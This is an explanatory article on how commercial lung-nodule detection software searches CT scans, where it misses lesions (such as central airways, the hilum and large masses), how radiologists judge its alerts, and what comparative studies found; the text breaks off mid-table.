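# How radiologists learn the blind spots of a lung-nodule AI tool and decide when to dismiss its alerts

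## Lung nodules, the software that marks them and how it is scored

A lung nodule is a small rounded opacity in the lung that appears on a scan as a pale spot against the dark, air-filled tissue around it. Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to mark possible nodules on CT scans and chest X-rays. The software sometimes marks ordinary vessels, bone or scars, and it misses some real nodules, more often in certain parts of the chest than in others. The radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images and is responsible for the report, has to learn how far to trust the software in each area.

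### Harmless nodules and dangerous ones

*Fleischner Society glossary of terms for thoracic imaging* (Bankier, 2024) limits nodules to an average diameter of 30 mm; anything larger is a mass. Nodules also differ in density. A solid nodule is opaque, a ground-glass nodule is a faint haze that leaves vessels visible, and a part-solid nodule combines the two.

About 30% of chest CT scans show a lung nodule that nobody was looking for, according to *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025). Most do no harm. The review *Pulmonary nodules* lists harmless causes such as temporary inflammation, granulomas (small knots of tissue left by an infection), hamartomas (benign growths) and lymph nodes inside the lung, as well as early and invasive lung cancers and metastases from tumours elsewhere. Larger nodules are more likely to be malignant. In the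 studies that Masci and colleagues summarise, at most 1% of nodules under 5 mm were malignant, compared with 6 to 28% of those between 5 and 10 mm and 64 to 82% of those above 2 cm. Nodules of 3 to 5 mm make up about half of all those found on CT, according to *Solid Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Less Than or Equal to 250 mm3*.

Some nodules show visible evidence that they are benign. *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, written for Australia and New Zealand, does not call for referral when a nodule contains fat or certain patterns of calcium, or when a solid nodule has stayed the same for two years. Many other nodules remain uncertain and need follow-up. For a single solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm, the usual advice is another CT after 6 to 12 months. According to the *Committee discussion* from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on new technologies, a patient representative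 said that anxiety during this wait can last a long time, and that a clear follow-up scan reduces it but does not remove it.

A missed nodule can matter because doctors treat lung cancer most successfully when it is small. In *Epidemiological characteristics and risk factors of lung cancer*, a Chinese study of people with incidental nodules, 2,087 of the 2,310 nodules that pathologists confirmed as malignant were at stage 0 or I, the earliest stages. This illustrates what early detection makes possible, but the study covered only nodules that had been found, so it doesn't measure what happens after a miss. A miss can also have legal consequences for hospitals. In *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system*, for which Farič, Hinder and colleagues (2023) interviewed users of a nodule tool, one British consultant spoke of paying out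 half a million pounds over a missed nodule.

"False positive" has two meanings in this field. *Lung Cancer Screening* reports that about 96% of positive screens in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of CT screening, were false positives, meaning that the scan looked suspicious but the person did not have cancer. Most of these people did have a nodule. For detection software, a false positive is an alert on something that is not a nodule, such as a vessel. An alert on a harmless granuloma therefore counts as correct, even though the patient gains nothing from it.

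### From the edge of the lung to the middle of the chest

A chest X-ray is a single flat image in which the ribs, heart, vessels and diaphragm overlap. A CT scanner measures the chest from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a stack of cross-sections. Bankier asks for slices no thicker than 1.5 mm to identify ground-glass opacity accurately; at that thickness, a chest 30 cm tall yields 200 images. A vessel running straight through a slice can look as round as a nodule. The radiologist can tell them apart by scrolling to the slices above and below, where the vessel continues and the nodule ends, but can't make this check on a single X-ray.

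The background around a nodule changes from the outside of the lung inward. The pleura, a thin double membrane, wraps the lung. Just inside it, the airways are too fine to show on a normal scan and the vessels are thin threads, so a solid 6 mm nodule appears as a bright dot on a nearly black field. Further in, the vessels join into thicker branches, arteries and airways run side by side, and the fissures appear. These are folds of pleura that divide the right lung into three lobes and the left into two. More of the normal structures in this region are similar to a nodule in size and brightness.

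The hilum is the area on the inner face of each lung where the main airway and large vessels enter. Arteries, veins, bronchi, lymph nodes and nerves crowd together there. The windpipe and the main bronchi, which connect it to each hilum, make up the central airways. An endobronchial lesion grows inside a bronchus and may narrow or block it. The mediastinum, the central part of the chest between the lungs, surrounds the windpipe and holds the heart, the great vessels, the gullet and many lymph nodes. It contains almost no air outside the airways, so a tumour there lies against tissue of much the same density.

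The lung and mediastinum also interlock. Part of the right lower lobe, for example, extends behind the heart to the esophagus, in a pocket called the azygoesophageal recess. Small lesions there are often invisible on X-rays, which is why Bankier singles out the recess for attention on CT.

Cancers do arise in this inner region. Masci and colleagues note that squamous cell carcinoma, one of the main types of lung cancer, appears more often near the hila, whereas adenocarcinoma, another main type, is more common in the periphery. How often a hospital sees central tumours depends on its patients. Only 29 of the 2,310 malignant nodules in the Chinese study were squamous, but the study probably undercounted tumours that begin in a large bronchus, because it enrolled people whose scans had shown a nodule.

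At least one tool is known to be weak in the same region. A consultant whom Farič and colleagues interviewed said that the software could overlook even big lesions where the lung's vessels meet the mediastinum, and named the inside of the central airways as a second blind spot. Both blind spots result from how such software searches a scan, which the next section explains. People find the area hard as well. Clinical experts told NICE that human readers miss nodules because the nodules are small, vary in shape and lie close to structures such as blood vessels.

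### What the radiologist sees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this kind of product computer-assisted detection. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, defines it as software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. The software usually does this with an alert, which is a mark on the image. The mark may be a circle or a traced outline, with a solid or dashed line. The FDA warns manufacturers that such details, along with the number of marks and their distance from the lesion, can affect how well the clinician performs.

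Alerts reach the radiologist through the hospital's image archive, where staff store and read all scans. The tool that Farič and colleagues studied, Veye Lung Nodules from the company Aidence, runs in the background on every eligible scan and compares it with the most recent earlier scan, if there is one. When the radiologist opens the examination, it already includes an extra labelled image. One consultant recalled that older software required starting a separate program, typing in the patient's name, finding the scan again and pressing a button. The output usually includes measurements as well as the mark. The tool evaluated at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* reports the number of nodules detected and each one's lobe, image number, mean diameter and volume.

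Radiologists meet these alerts in two settings. In lung cancer screening, people at raised risk, mostly current or former heavy smokers, have a low-dose CT without contrast dye, and the purpose of the scan is to find nodules. Elsewhere in hospital practice, the scan may have been done for an injury or a heart complaint, and any nodule is an incidental finding. These scans use a higher dose, the patient may have received contrast, other lung disease is more common, and the reader may have no special training in chest imaging. For reasons like these, NICE judged that results from screening probably do not carry over to other scans. NICE's *Recommendations* limit the software to research when it is used outside screening. Screening centres may use it alongside a clinician's own review if they collect further evidence.

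Hospitals can also choose when the alerts appear. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) sets out the options for the European Society of Thoracic Imaging. The software can be a second reader, with the alerts switched on only after the radiologist has read the scan alone, or a concurrent reader, with the alerts available from the start. In several studies that the paper cites, concurrent reading took less time and performance was only minimally poorer. In a third arrangement, the software reads first and the radiologist checks only its results. This was not licensed for clinical use when the paper was written, and Gleeson, Revel and colleagues worried that junior doctors on call might end up working this way anyway.

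Second reading makes it easier to learn how a tool behaves because the radiologist forms an opinion before the alerts appear. The radiologist can then see which nodules only they found and which only the software marked. These are harder to tell apart in concurrent reading.

A scan may also have no alerts because the software has not finished processing it. A trainee told Farič and colleagues that when on call, he or she often reports a scan without waiting for the software to finish.

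### Scoring the alerts

Researchers score a tool by comparing its alerts with a reference standard that establishes which spots are nodules. The standard is the judgement of a panel of experts or later proof, such as a biopsy. This comparison gives three quantities.

- **Sensitivity** (S) is the share of real nodules that the software marks. A real nodule left unmarked is a false negative.
- **False positives per scan** (F) is the average number of wrong alerts on one examination.
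- **Positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of alerts that are real nodules.

The software gives each candidate spot a score and shows an alert only above a certain value, the operating threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more nodules (higher sensitivity) but also marks more false positives. A manufacturer can plot sensitivity against false positives for every possible threshold, but a hospital uses only one. That threshold may vary between hospitals, since the developer of Veye adjusted the settings for individual hospitals.

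The PPV matters most to someone looking at an alert, and the software alone does not determine it. If the average scan contains n real nodules, the tool marks S·n of them correctly and adds F wrong alerts, so

PPV = S·n / (S·n + F).

A hypothetical tool has a sensitivity of 0.9, produces 0.5 false positives per scan and is used in two clinics. In the first, the average scan has two nodules (n = 2). In the second, there is one nodule for every ten scans (n = 0.1).

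| Per 100 scans | Common nodules | Rare nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Real nodules | 200 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 9 |
| False positives | 50 | 50 |
| Nodules left unmarked | 20 | 1 |
| PPV | 180/230 = 78% | 9/59 = 15% |

The tool is the same in both columns. In the first clinic, nearly four in five alerts are correct, so a radiologist who dismissed them freely would miss real nodules. In the second, fewer than one in six is correct, so radiologists would usually dismiss them. But the tool misses twenty nodules per hundred scans in the first clinic and only one in the second, so a scan without alerts is much more reassuring where nodules are rare.

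The example holds F constant, but the experts who advised NICE expected more false positives outside screening, because other lung diseases produce structures that resemble nodules. The economic model that NICE considered assumed that 50.9% of people in screening and 94.9% of people with symptoms suggesting lung cancer have at least one nodule, but the experts thought both figures were too high. Sensitivity also depends on whether it is calculated by nodule or by person. If a patient has three nodules and the software marks only the largest, its sensitivity by nodule is one in three, but it has correctly identified the patient as having nodules. NICE preferred to count by person, since clinicians usually base their decision on the largest nodule.

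An overall sensitivity figure can also hide a blind spot. If 90% of nodules lie out in the lung, where a tool finds 95% of them, and 10% lie near the hilum, where it finds 45%, its overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. A radiologist who knew only the overall figure would trust the tool slightly too little over most of the lung and far too much near the hilum.

All these figures summarize many scans, and they depend on a reference standard, such as a biopsy or follow-up scan, that comes after the radiologist has read the scan, if at all. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described to Knowable Magazine the difficulty of ensuring that, when radiologist and software disagree, the radiologist accepts the output every time it is right and dismisses it every time it is wrong. An alert at least gives the radiologist a spot to examine, but when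 the software marks nothing, the radiologist must decide without that help whether the lung is clear or the tool has missed something.

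## How the software searches a scan and why it fails in certain places

Nodule detectors work through a CT scan in stages. They usually prepare the scan, propose candidate spots, and then discard the candidates that do not resemble nodules (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016). *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, the paper that describes this sequence, reports the results of LUNA16, a public contest in which research groups and companies ran their detectors on the same 888 scans. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system from the French company Median Technologies, with more steps in much the same order. If one stage drops a lesion, later stages cannot recover it, so a miss can occur long before the software compares a score with the operating threshold.

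### From the scan to a list of candidates

A CT scan consists of voxels, small blocks that each hold one density value. Density is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), with air at −1,000 and water at 0. Healthy lung is mostly air and measures around −850 HU, while a solid nodule measures a little above 0. Because scanners produce voxels of different shapes, the software first resamples the scan into equal cubes by estimating values between the measured ones. Coarse cubes blur the smallest nodules. One LUNA16 system used cubes 0.5 mm a side and another used 1 mm cubes, while an older detector halved the width and height of every image.

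Resampling a scan into fine cubes cannot restore detail that the original slices lack. In a 5 mm slice, each value is an average over 5 mm of depth. A solid nodule 3 mm tall might have a density of 30 HU and sit in lung at −850 HU. If it lies wholly within one slice, the voxel through its centre has a density of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−850) = −322 HU. If it straddles two slices equally, the voxel in each has a density of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × (−850) = −586 HU, which is the density of a ground-glass nodule.

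The LUNA16 organisers discarded scans with slices thicker than 3 mm, so a detector developed on their data has not been trained on thick slices. Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, ran two commercial tools on 5 mm slices from a Japanese hospital and attributed some of the misses to this mismatch. Thicker slices necessarily blur the image, but how many misses the blurring caused is less certain, because the team did not run the tools on thin slices from the same patients.

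The software then outlines the lungs. This outline, or mask, limits the search to the lungs, which prevents false positives in places like the spine or abdomen. One LUNA16 entry made the mask by growing a region through the air-filled lung and excluding the windpipe, while Bodard and colleagues use neural networks. Their system drops any detection whose surrounding box does not overlap the mask. The LUNA16 organisers also discarded candidates outside the lung, but they allowed a 10 mm margin because the outline can leave out nodules attached to the lung wall. Such a nodule has much the same density as the wall, so the boundary between them is hard to see in the image.

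Inside the mask, the software looks for candidates. Older detectors do this with explicit geometry. One LUNA16 detector calculates two curvatures at each voxel, k₁ and k₂, which measure how sharply a surface through that point bends in two perpendicular directions. It combines them into a shape index:

shape index = (2/π) · arctan[(k₁ + k₂) / (k₁ − k₂)].

A ball bends equally in both directions, and as k₁ and k₂ become equal, the index approaches 1. A straight tube bends around its circumference but not along its length, so k₂ = 0 and the index is 0.5. The calculation can therefore separate a nodule from a vessel even when both look round in a single slice. It works less well where vessels branch, because the surface there can bulge in both directions, as a nodule does. It also works less well where a nodule joins a vessel, because the surface at the junction is saddle-shaped, with an index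 near 0, and less of the nodule's round surface remains.

*Multi-scale analysis of lung computed tomography images* (2009) reports that most false positives from a filter for dot-like shapes were vessel crossings. Seventeen years later, Watanabe and colleagues still found branching vessels among the common false positives of commercial tools.

Other detectors start from density. One in LUNA16, designed for nodules with a ground-glass component, searches only voxels between −750 and −300 HU and removes thin structures from what is left. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a ground-glass nodule of −821 HU that two commercial tools missed. That density is below the LUNA16 detector's range, so it would be very unlikely to find the nodule either.

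Newer systems also use a neural network for this stage, but the candidate list still limits which nodules the later stages can find. *An automated system for lung nodule detection in low-dose computed tomography* (2007) had already made this point. In the LUNA16 contest, the best single candidate detector found 92.9% of the nodules. When the organisers merged the lists from five detectors, the combined list included 1,166 of the 1,186 nodules, or 98.3%, with about 850 candidates per scan. The other 20 nodules were lost before scoring began, and the best scoring network levelled off at exactly 98.3% sensitivity, however many false positives the organisers allowed.

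### Scoring, filtering and the operating threshold

There are about 650 candidates for every real nodule, so most of the work is rejecting false ones. A neural network scores each candidate using a small region of the scan around it. One LUNA16 entry used nine cross-sections, each 50 mm wide, cut through the candidate at different angles. Another combined boxes of three sizes to include more of the surroundings. *NoduleNet* (2019) combines candidate detection, scoring and outlining in a single network, but it still has a separate branch for rejecting false positives, which uses features from a small area around the candidate.

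If this region is small, it may cut off a vessel before it is clear that the vessel continues. A mass wider than the region fills it completely and leaves no edge to recognise.

Filters remove further marks, before or after scoring. The Median system measures each detection, discards any smaller than 4 mm or larger than 40 mm, and merges those that overlap. The LUNA16 organisers merged candidates less than 5 mm apart, which could turn two neighbouring nodules into one. In its standard configuration, the Median system took about 25 minutes on average to process a scan.

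The operating threshold applies only at this stage. In the invented scan below, the software has proposed four of the five real lesions, along with four normal or harmless structures.

| Spot on the scan | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm solid nodule at the edge of the lung | 0.96 | Correct alert | Correct alert |
| 5 mm solid nodule at the edge of the lung | 0.81 | Correct alert | Correct alert |
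| Branching vessel near the hilum | 0.66 | False positive | False positive |
| 8 mm nodule touching a hilar vessel | 0.48 | Missed | Correct alert |
| Scar | 0.44 | No alert | False positive |
| Ground-glass nodule | 0.33 | Missed | Correct alert |
| End of a rib | 0.31 | No alert | False positive |
| Vessel in cross-section | 0.12 | No alert | No alert |
| Lesion inside a bronchus | None | Missed | Missed |
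| **Sensitivity** | | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |
| **False positives** | | 1 | 3 |
| **PPV** | | 2/3 = 67% | 4/7 = 57% |

At the lower threshold, the software marks two more lesions and two more false positives. No threshold would keep the nodule at the hilum and remove the branching vessel, because the vessel has the higher score. Even at a threshold of zero, the software would miss the lesion inside the bronchus, because that lesion is not among its candidates.

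Lowering the threshold of a real detector also eventually brings little benefit. In *Artificial intelligence for the detection of airway nodules in chest CT scans*, Hendrix, Hendrix and colleagues (2025) built a detector for lesions inside the airways and published its thresholds. False positives were more common in patients with an airway nodule than in those without one.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positives per scan, no airway nodule | False positives per scan, airway nodule present |
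|---|---|---|---|
| 0.496 | 66.3% | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.357 | 75.1% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.165 | 77.4% | 1.00 | 1.72 |

The first reduction raises sensitivity by almost nine percentage points. The second raises it by little more than two, while false positives in patients without airway nodules rise fourfold. Hendrix and colleagues chose the middle setting.

### What the training scans contain

A network's scores depend on the examples in its training data, and companies disclose little about these. Three companies with products in LUNA16 withheld a detailed description, citing commercial confidentiality. One was Aidence, whose tool Veye has the central blind spots that a British consultant noticed. Aidence did disclose that it trained its 2016 entry on scans from the National Lung Screening Trial. The product may have changed since, but it started with screening scans.

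Public collections show more clearly what developers have counted as a nodule. The most widely used, LIDC-IDRI, has 1,018 scans from seven academic centres. Four radiologists read every scan, first alone and then with the others' marks in view, and they did not have to agree. They sorted lesions into nodules of 3 mm or more, nodules below 3 mm, and "non-nodules", meaning any other abnormality in the lung. According to *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer*, the nodules range from 3 to 30 mm. The radiologists often disagreed. Armato reports in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* that 2,669 lesions were marked as nodules of 3 mm or more by at least one radiologist, but only 928 of them by all four.

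LUNA16 used scans from LIDC-IDRI but counted a lesion only if it measured at least 3 mm and three of the four radiologists had marked it as a nodule. That left 1,186 nodules: 933 solid, 189 part-solid and 64 purely ground-glass. The organisers ignored alerts on the other findings, which included 11,509 marks on tiny nodules and 19,004 on non-nodules, reasoning that these are real abnormalities and so an alert on one is not truly wrong. Bodard and colleagues object that this inflates the scores. Ignoring these alerts also gives a developer who tunes a detector on LUNA16 little reason to suppress alerts on scars that radiologists had recorded as non-nodules.

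Some nodules are also missing from the labels. Setio and colleagues asked four experts to review detections that the contest had counted as false positives, and at least three of the four accepted 69 of these as nodules of 3 mm or more. Most of the nodules that the original readers had overlooked were small or faint, so training a network on the uncorrected labels would have meant using some faint nodules as examples of normal lung.

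Researchers often attribute weak spots to training sets that contain mostly small, solitary nodules at the edge of the lung. The two collections partly fit this description, since their definitions exclude masses over 30 mm and LUNA16 averages only 1.3 counted nodules per scan. But neither collection requires a nodule to be solitary or peripheral, so any shortage of central nodules comes from where nodules happened to occur and which ones the radiologists agreed on.

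A type of nodule that is rare in the training data does not always become a blind spot. LUNA16 scored each detector by its average sensitivity at seven false positive rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan. Most entries did much worse on ground-glass nodules, which made up only 5% of the total, but the best scoring network reached 0.908 on ground-glass nodules and 0.907 on solid ones. The ground-glass score is imprecise because it is based on only 64 nodules, but it suggests that a network's design matters as well as its training examples.

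### Why the middle of the chest is difficult

The software could miss central lesions because its outline of the lung leaves them out, because it confuses them with vessels, because they sit inside an airway, or because its training data contain too few of them. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

The software can miss nodules when it outlines the lung incorrectly. *A multiscale Laplacian of Gaussian (LoG) filtering approach to pulmonary nodule detection* (2019) describes a detector that missed one solid nodule out of 499. The nodule was at the top of the lung, outside the outline, or mask, even though the software had already expanded the mask. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, most of the solid nodules that the program missed were outside the area it had recognised as lung. Both tools that Liang and colleagues tested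 missed a nodule attached to the pleura, probably because the software had treated it as part of the chest wall.

The only locations these sources give, though, are the top of the lung and its outer surface. At the hilum, the outline has to cut across vessels and bronchi that run from the mediastinum into the lung, with no sharp change in density to follow. Outlines are probably no more reliable there than along the ribs, but this is an inference from anatomy. A system that removes detections outside the lung mask will lose a tumour in the mediastinum unless the tumour's bounding box reaches into the lung.

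Vessels cause false positives. Setio and colleagues list large vessels and other mediastinal structures among the main false positives, along with scars and spinal abnormalities. The airway detector of Hendrix and colleagues sometimes marked vessels at the hilum.

The evidence that vessels also hide real nodules is good but less direct. In *Does a Deep Learning–Based Computer-Assisted Diagnosis System Outperform Conventional Double Reading*, a tool missed 14 of 261 nodules. Nine of the 14 touched a vessel and the other five touched the pleura. Ten measured between 1 and 3 cm, so small size does not explain most of the misses. One was a ground-glass nodule near the right hilum that wrapped around the vessels. This pattern fits the geometry of the shape index, but it does not show whether the software failed to propose these nodules or proposed them and scored them too low. *Performance of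 computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in low-dose CT* notes that radiologists can also confuse a central nodule with a vessel, so some of the difficulty is in the image itself.

An endobronchial lesion is attached to the wall of a bronchus and lacks the dark lung that surrounds a typical nodule. It has air on one side and, in the central airways, the soft tissue of the mediastinum just beyond the wall. Some detectors exclude the windpipe from the search. One of the two tools in Liang and colleagues' study missed a solid nodule inside a bronchus of the right upper lobe. The researchers presume that the algorithm classified the nodule as bronchial wall or as a vessel, but they could not inspect the algorithm to confirm this.

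Hendrix and colleagues extended the search region to the windpipe and main bronchi, pre-trained their networks on LUNA16, and then trained them on scans from 160 patients with airway nodules and 160 without. The detector found 75.1% of the airway nodules, and 79.0% of those that were tumours. Such software can therefore find these lesions when its search region and training examples include them. The study does not show which of the two changes mattered more. It also does not show how badly an ordinary nodule detector would have done, because nobody ran one on the same scans. As far as Hendrix and colleagues knew, no one had tested any earlier system on airway nodules.

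Their detector still had weak spots. It found 96.2% of the tumours they rated relatively obvious, which filled most of a large airway, but only 51.7% of the very subtle ones in the smaller bronchi. More surprisingly, it found only 75.4% of the most obvious tumours. These often block the bronchus, so the lung beyond collapses and the tumour no longer has the outline of a nodule, which may be why the detector missed some that a radiologist could hardly overlook. Each group contained fewer than 30 tumours and the margins of error are wide, but the explanation is plausible.

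The argument that training data explains these failures rests mostly on the pattern of errors. Watanabe and colleagues tested two tools, one of which was weaker on central nodules and the other on masses of 30 mm or more. They attribute such failures to training on screening scans, where most nodules are small, solitary and peripheral. They may be right, but they had no access to either tool's training data. A direct test would be to train the same detector twice, once with additional central lesions and once without, and compare the two versions on the same scans.

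### Diseased lungs and scans with many nodules

Much of the lung in a hospital scan may be abnormal. In consolidation, fluid or cells replace the air, making the affected lung nearly as dense as a solid nodule. A nodule inside it therefore has little contrast, and the software's outline of the lung may exclude the whole area. Scarring diseases add false positives instead. Setio and colleagues found that even mild interstitial lung disease, which thickens and scars the tissue between the air sacs, can lead to many wrong marks.

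Researchers tend to exclude patients with consolidation, so it is hard to say how often it makes software miss a nodule. Liang and colleagues excluded people with diffuse lung disease or massive consolidation, and Hendrix and colleagues excluded scans with extensive collapse or consolidation. Watanabe and colleagues included consolidation, but it accompanied only eight of their 353 nodules. It clearly hampered one of the radiologists. It had no measurable effect on either tool, but eight cases are too few to prove much.

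Watanabe and colleagues also found that one of their tools detected fewer nodules in patients who had ten or more. They suggest that this could be because the tool was trained on scans with one or two nodules. Merging neighbouring candidates could also explain it. But all 138 nodules in this group came from six patients, so something else about those scans might be responsible. The other tool showed no such effect.

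### Misses by design

The software misses some of these lesions by mistake and leaves others unmarked because its developers never intended it to find them. The screen looks the same in both cases. A radiologist can learn about the design limits from the documentation before using the tool, but errors show up only in testing or in use.

Nodule size is the most common limit. According to the package inserts that Watanabe and colleagues consulted, Fujifilm's tool looks for solid nodules from 3 mm and ground-glass nodules from 5 mm, while Plusman's looks for all nodules from 2 mm. If neither tool flags a 4 mm ground-glass nodule, only Plusman's has missed a nodule within its stated range. Different size limits also distort comparisons between tools. Watanabe and colleagues based their reference standard on Fujifilm's limits, so they counted a correct Plusman alert on a 2 mm nodule as a false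 positive.

A nodule's density can also limit detection. Visia CT Lung, one of the commercial products in LUNA16, had FDA approval for solid nodules only. Its average sensitivity was 0.775 for solid nodules and 0.033 for ground-glass nodules, which the manufacturer had never claimed it could find.

The Median system has the most explicit limits. Bodard and colleagues restrict it to solid and part-solid nodules of 4 to 30 mm within the lung tissue, and leave hilar and mediastinal lesions and pure ground-glass nodules entirely to the radiologist. Because the system is designed to pick out cancers, it is also not an error when it leaves a harmless nodule unmarked. Their evaluation likewise excluded hilar and mediastinal cancers, malignant masses over 30 mm, and patients whose only malignant nodules were pure ground-glass. On the remaining trial scans, the system found 99.3% of malignant nodules,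 with one false positive for every two scans. A hospital that read only this figure could easily assume it covered the hilum, where the system is not intended to be used and this evaluation did not test it.

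## What commercial tools miss and what they mark wrongly

A manufacturer's trial can leave out the hardest lesions, as Median's did. Hospital researchers have tested products on more ordinary patients, but few break the results down by region. In the most detailed recent comparison on CT, Watanabe and colleagues at the University of Yamanashi in Japan tested two commercial tools and two radiologists on the same scans.

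### Two tools and two radiologists

The 102 patients had a chest CT between April and October 2023, and all had confirmed or suspected lung cancer, including cancers that had spread to the lungs from elsewhere. The two radiologists, with 19 and 5 years of experience in chest imaging, read the 5 mm slices without clinical information and marked every nodule or mass above the size limits, including those too harmless to mention in an ordinary report. The tools, from Fujifilm and Plusman, ran at their standard settings.

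Two other radiologists set the reference standard. The first read the scans, and the second then reviewed those findings alongside the clinical and pathology reports and the marks of both readers and both tools. They settled on 353 lesions, about 3.5 per patient. Of these, 99 were in the central part of the lung and 20 were masses of 30 mm or more.

| | Radiologist A (19 years) | Radiologist B (5 years) | Fujifilm | Plusman |
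|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 94.3% | 89.2% | 80.2% |
| Lesions missed, out of 353 | 34 | 20 | 38 | 70 |
| False positives per scan | 1.61 | 3.56 | 5.28 | 7.97 |
| PPV | 66.0% | 47.8% | 36.9% | 25.8% |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were more sensitive than the software. This is clearly true of Radiologist B, who had the highest sensitivity. But Fujifilm's tool missed only four more lesions than Radiologist A, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference in false positives is much larger. Fujifilm's tool made more than three times as many wrong marks per scan as Radiologist A, and Plusman's made about five times as many. Only about one in four of Plusman's alerts was on a lesion in the reference standard.

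### Which lesions each one missed

Watanabe and colleagues used odds ratios to compare how well each tool and radiologist detected different kinds of lesion. The odds of detection are the number of lesions found divided by the number missed. The published figures for Fujifilm's tool imply that it found 81 central lesions and missed 18, for odds of 4.5, and found 234 peripheral lesions and missed 20, for odds of 11.7. The odds ratio for central compared with peripheral lesions is therefore 4.5 / 11.7 = 0.38.

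A ratio of 1 would mean that location made no difference. The tool's sensitivity was 82% in the centre and 92% in the periphery, so a ratio of 0.38 does not mean that it finds only 38% as many lesions in the centre. Watanabe and colleagues also calculated adjusted ratios, which account for other differences between the lesions, such as whether they were solid. The counts below are derived from the unadjusted ratios and the totals.

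| | Kind of lesion | Found in this group | Found among the rest | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | Central | 81/99 = 82% | 234/254 = 92% | 0.35 (0.18–0.71) |
| Plusman | Mass of 30 mm or more | 11/20 = 55% | 272/333 = 82% | 0.24 (0.09–0.64) |
| Plusman | In a scan with ten or more nodules | 105/138 = 76% | 178/215 = 83% | 0.54 (0.31–0.95) |
| Radiologist A | Central | 84/99 = 85% | 235/254 = 93% | 0.40 (0.18–0.87) |
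| Radiologist B | Central | 90/99 = 91% | 243/254 = 96% | 0.45 (0.18–1.13) |
| Radiologist A | Ground-glass | 25/34 = 74% | 294/319 = 92% | 0.21 (0.07–0.61) |

The two tools have different blind spots. Fujifilm's performed poorly in the centre of the lung but had no clear weakness on masses. Plusman's performance varied little with location, but it missed nearly half the masses, which radiologists might least expect software to overlook. A radiologist who learned to distrust Fujifilm's tool near the hilum could not simply apply the same rule to Plusman's.

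A blind spot is also relative to how well the tool does in the rest of the lung. Fujifilm's tool found 82% of lesions in its weakest region, a slightly higher share than Plusman's tool found across the whole lung.

Software and people are both worse at detecting central lesions. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that expertise can overcome this weakness, because Radiologist B had no statistically significant weakness of any kind. The figures don't support this very well, since Radiologist B had fewer years of experience than Radiologist A, and their odds ratios for central lesions are almost the same. Radiologist B also had only 20 misses in total, too few to confirm a weakness or rule one out.

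Radiologist A missed 9 of the 34 ground-glass nodules, while Fujifilm's tool missed about 6 and Plusman's showed no clear weakness on them. In one published example, both tools marked a pure ground-glass nodule that both radiologists had missed. In other examples, both tools missed a large mass and a cancer with a cyst inside it, but both radiologists found them. Both tools appeared weak on such cystic lesions, but this is uncertain because there were only seven.

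The evidence about scans with many nodules is also weak. These scans came from just six patients, and the effect is statistically significant only after adjustment (the unadjusted odds ratio is 0.66, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.12). The regression appears to treat nodules from the same patient as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

### How far the Yamanashi results apply elsewhere

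The PPVs in particular depend on which patients are studied. Watanabe and colleagues selected people with known or suspected cancer, who had far more nodules than most patients. If Fujifilm's tool kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate in a clinic with one real nodule per scan, its PPV would fall from 37% to 0.892 / (0.892 + 5.28) = 14%.

The comparison between the two tools is not quite fair, because the reference standard followed Fujifilm's size limits. This could explain some of Plusman's false positives, but not the missed masses. The tools were also compared with just two radiologists at one hospital, who were reading for a study and looking only for nodules.

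The 5 mm slices probably lowered the tools' sensitivity. Watanabe and colleagues note that Fujifilm's tool had done well, with few false positives, in an earlier Japanese test on thin-slice screening scans. The patients in that test were also healthier, so slice thickness may not explain the whole difference.

Two studies of an openly available research detector isolate the effect of slice thickness better. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) degraded 21 LIDC-IDRI scans by computer, either adding noise to imitate a lower radiation dose or averaging neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones. Thicker slices limited detection more than noise did. The detector missed every nodule on two of the scans even before they were degraded.

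*Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) also found that, with slices 5 mm apart, sensitivity varied by up to 17.6 percentage points depending on where the nodule fell between them. Across all the spacings in the study, the detector found 92.4% of nodules more than twice as wide as the slice spacing, but only 61.4% of those no wider than it. At Yamanashi, 96 of the 353 lesions measured less than 6 mm, and many were therefore close to the slice spacing. The software could detect a small nodule on one scan and miss it on the next because the patient lay a few millimetres higher on the table.

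Neither study used a commercial product, and the size of the effect may be different for Fujifilm's or Plusman's tool.

### Disagreement in Boston and agreement in Dordrecht

A hospital that audits its own tool can get a very different impression depending on what it counts. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, published in May 2026, compares one FDA-cleared tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive chest CTs of adults, taken without contrast dye at Mass General Brigham. Eighteen specialist chest radiologists had written the reports with the tool's output available to them. Two researchers extracted the number, location, density and size of the nodules from each report, and a chest radiologist with 21 years of experience reviewed every scan where the report and the tool differed.

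| Result | Scans | Share of all 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 104 | 16.0% |
| Discrepancy about an actionable nodule | 340 | 52.3% |
| • whether the nodule was there | 180 | 27.7% |
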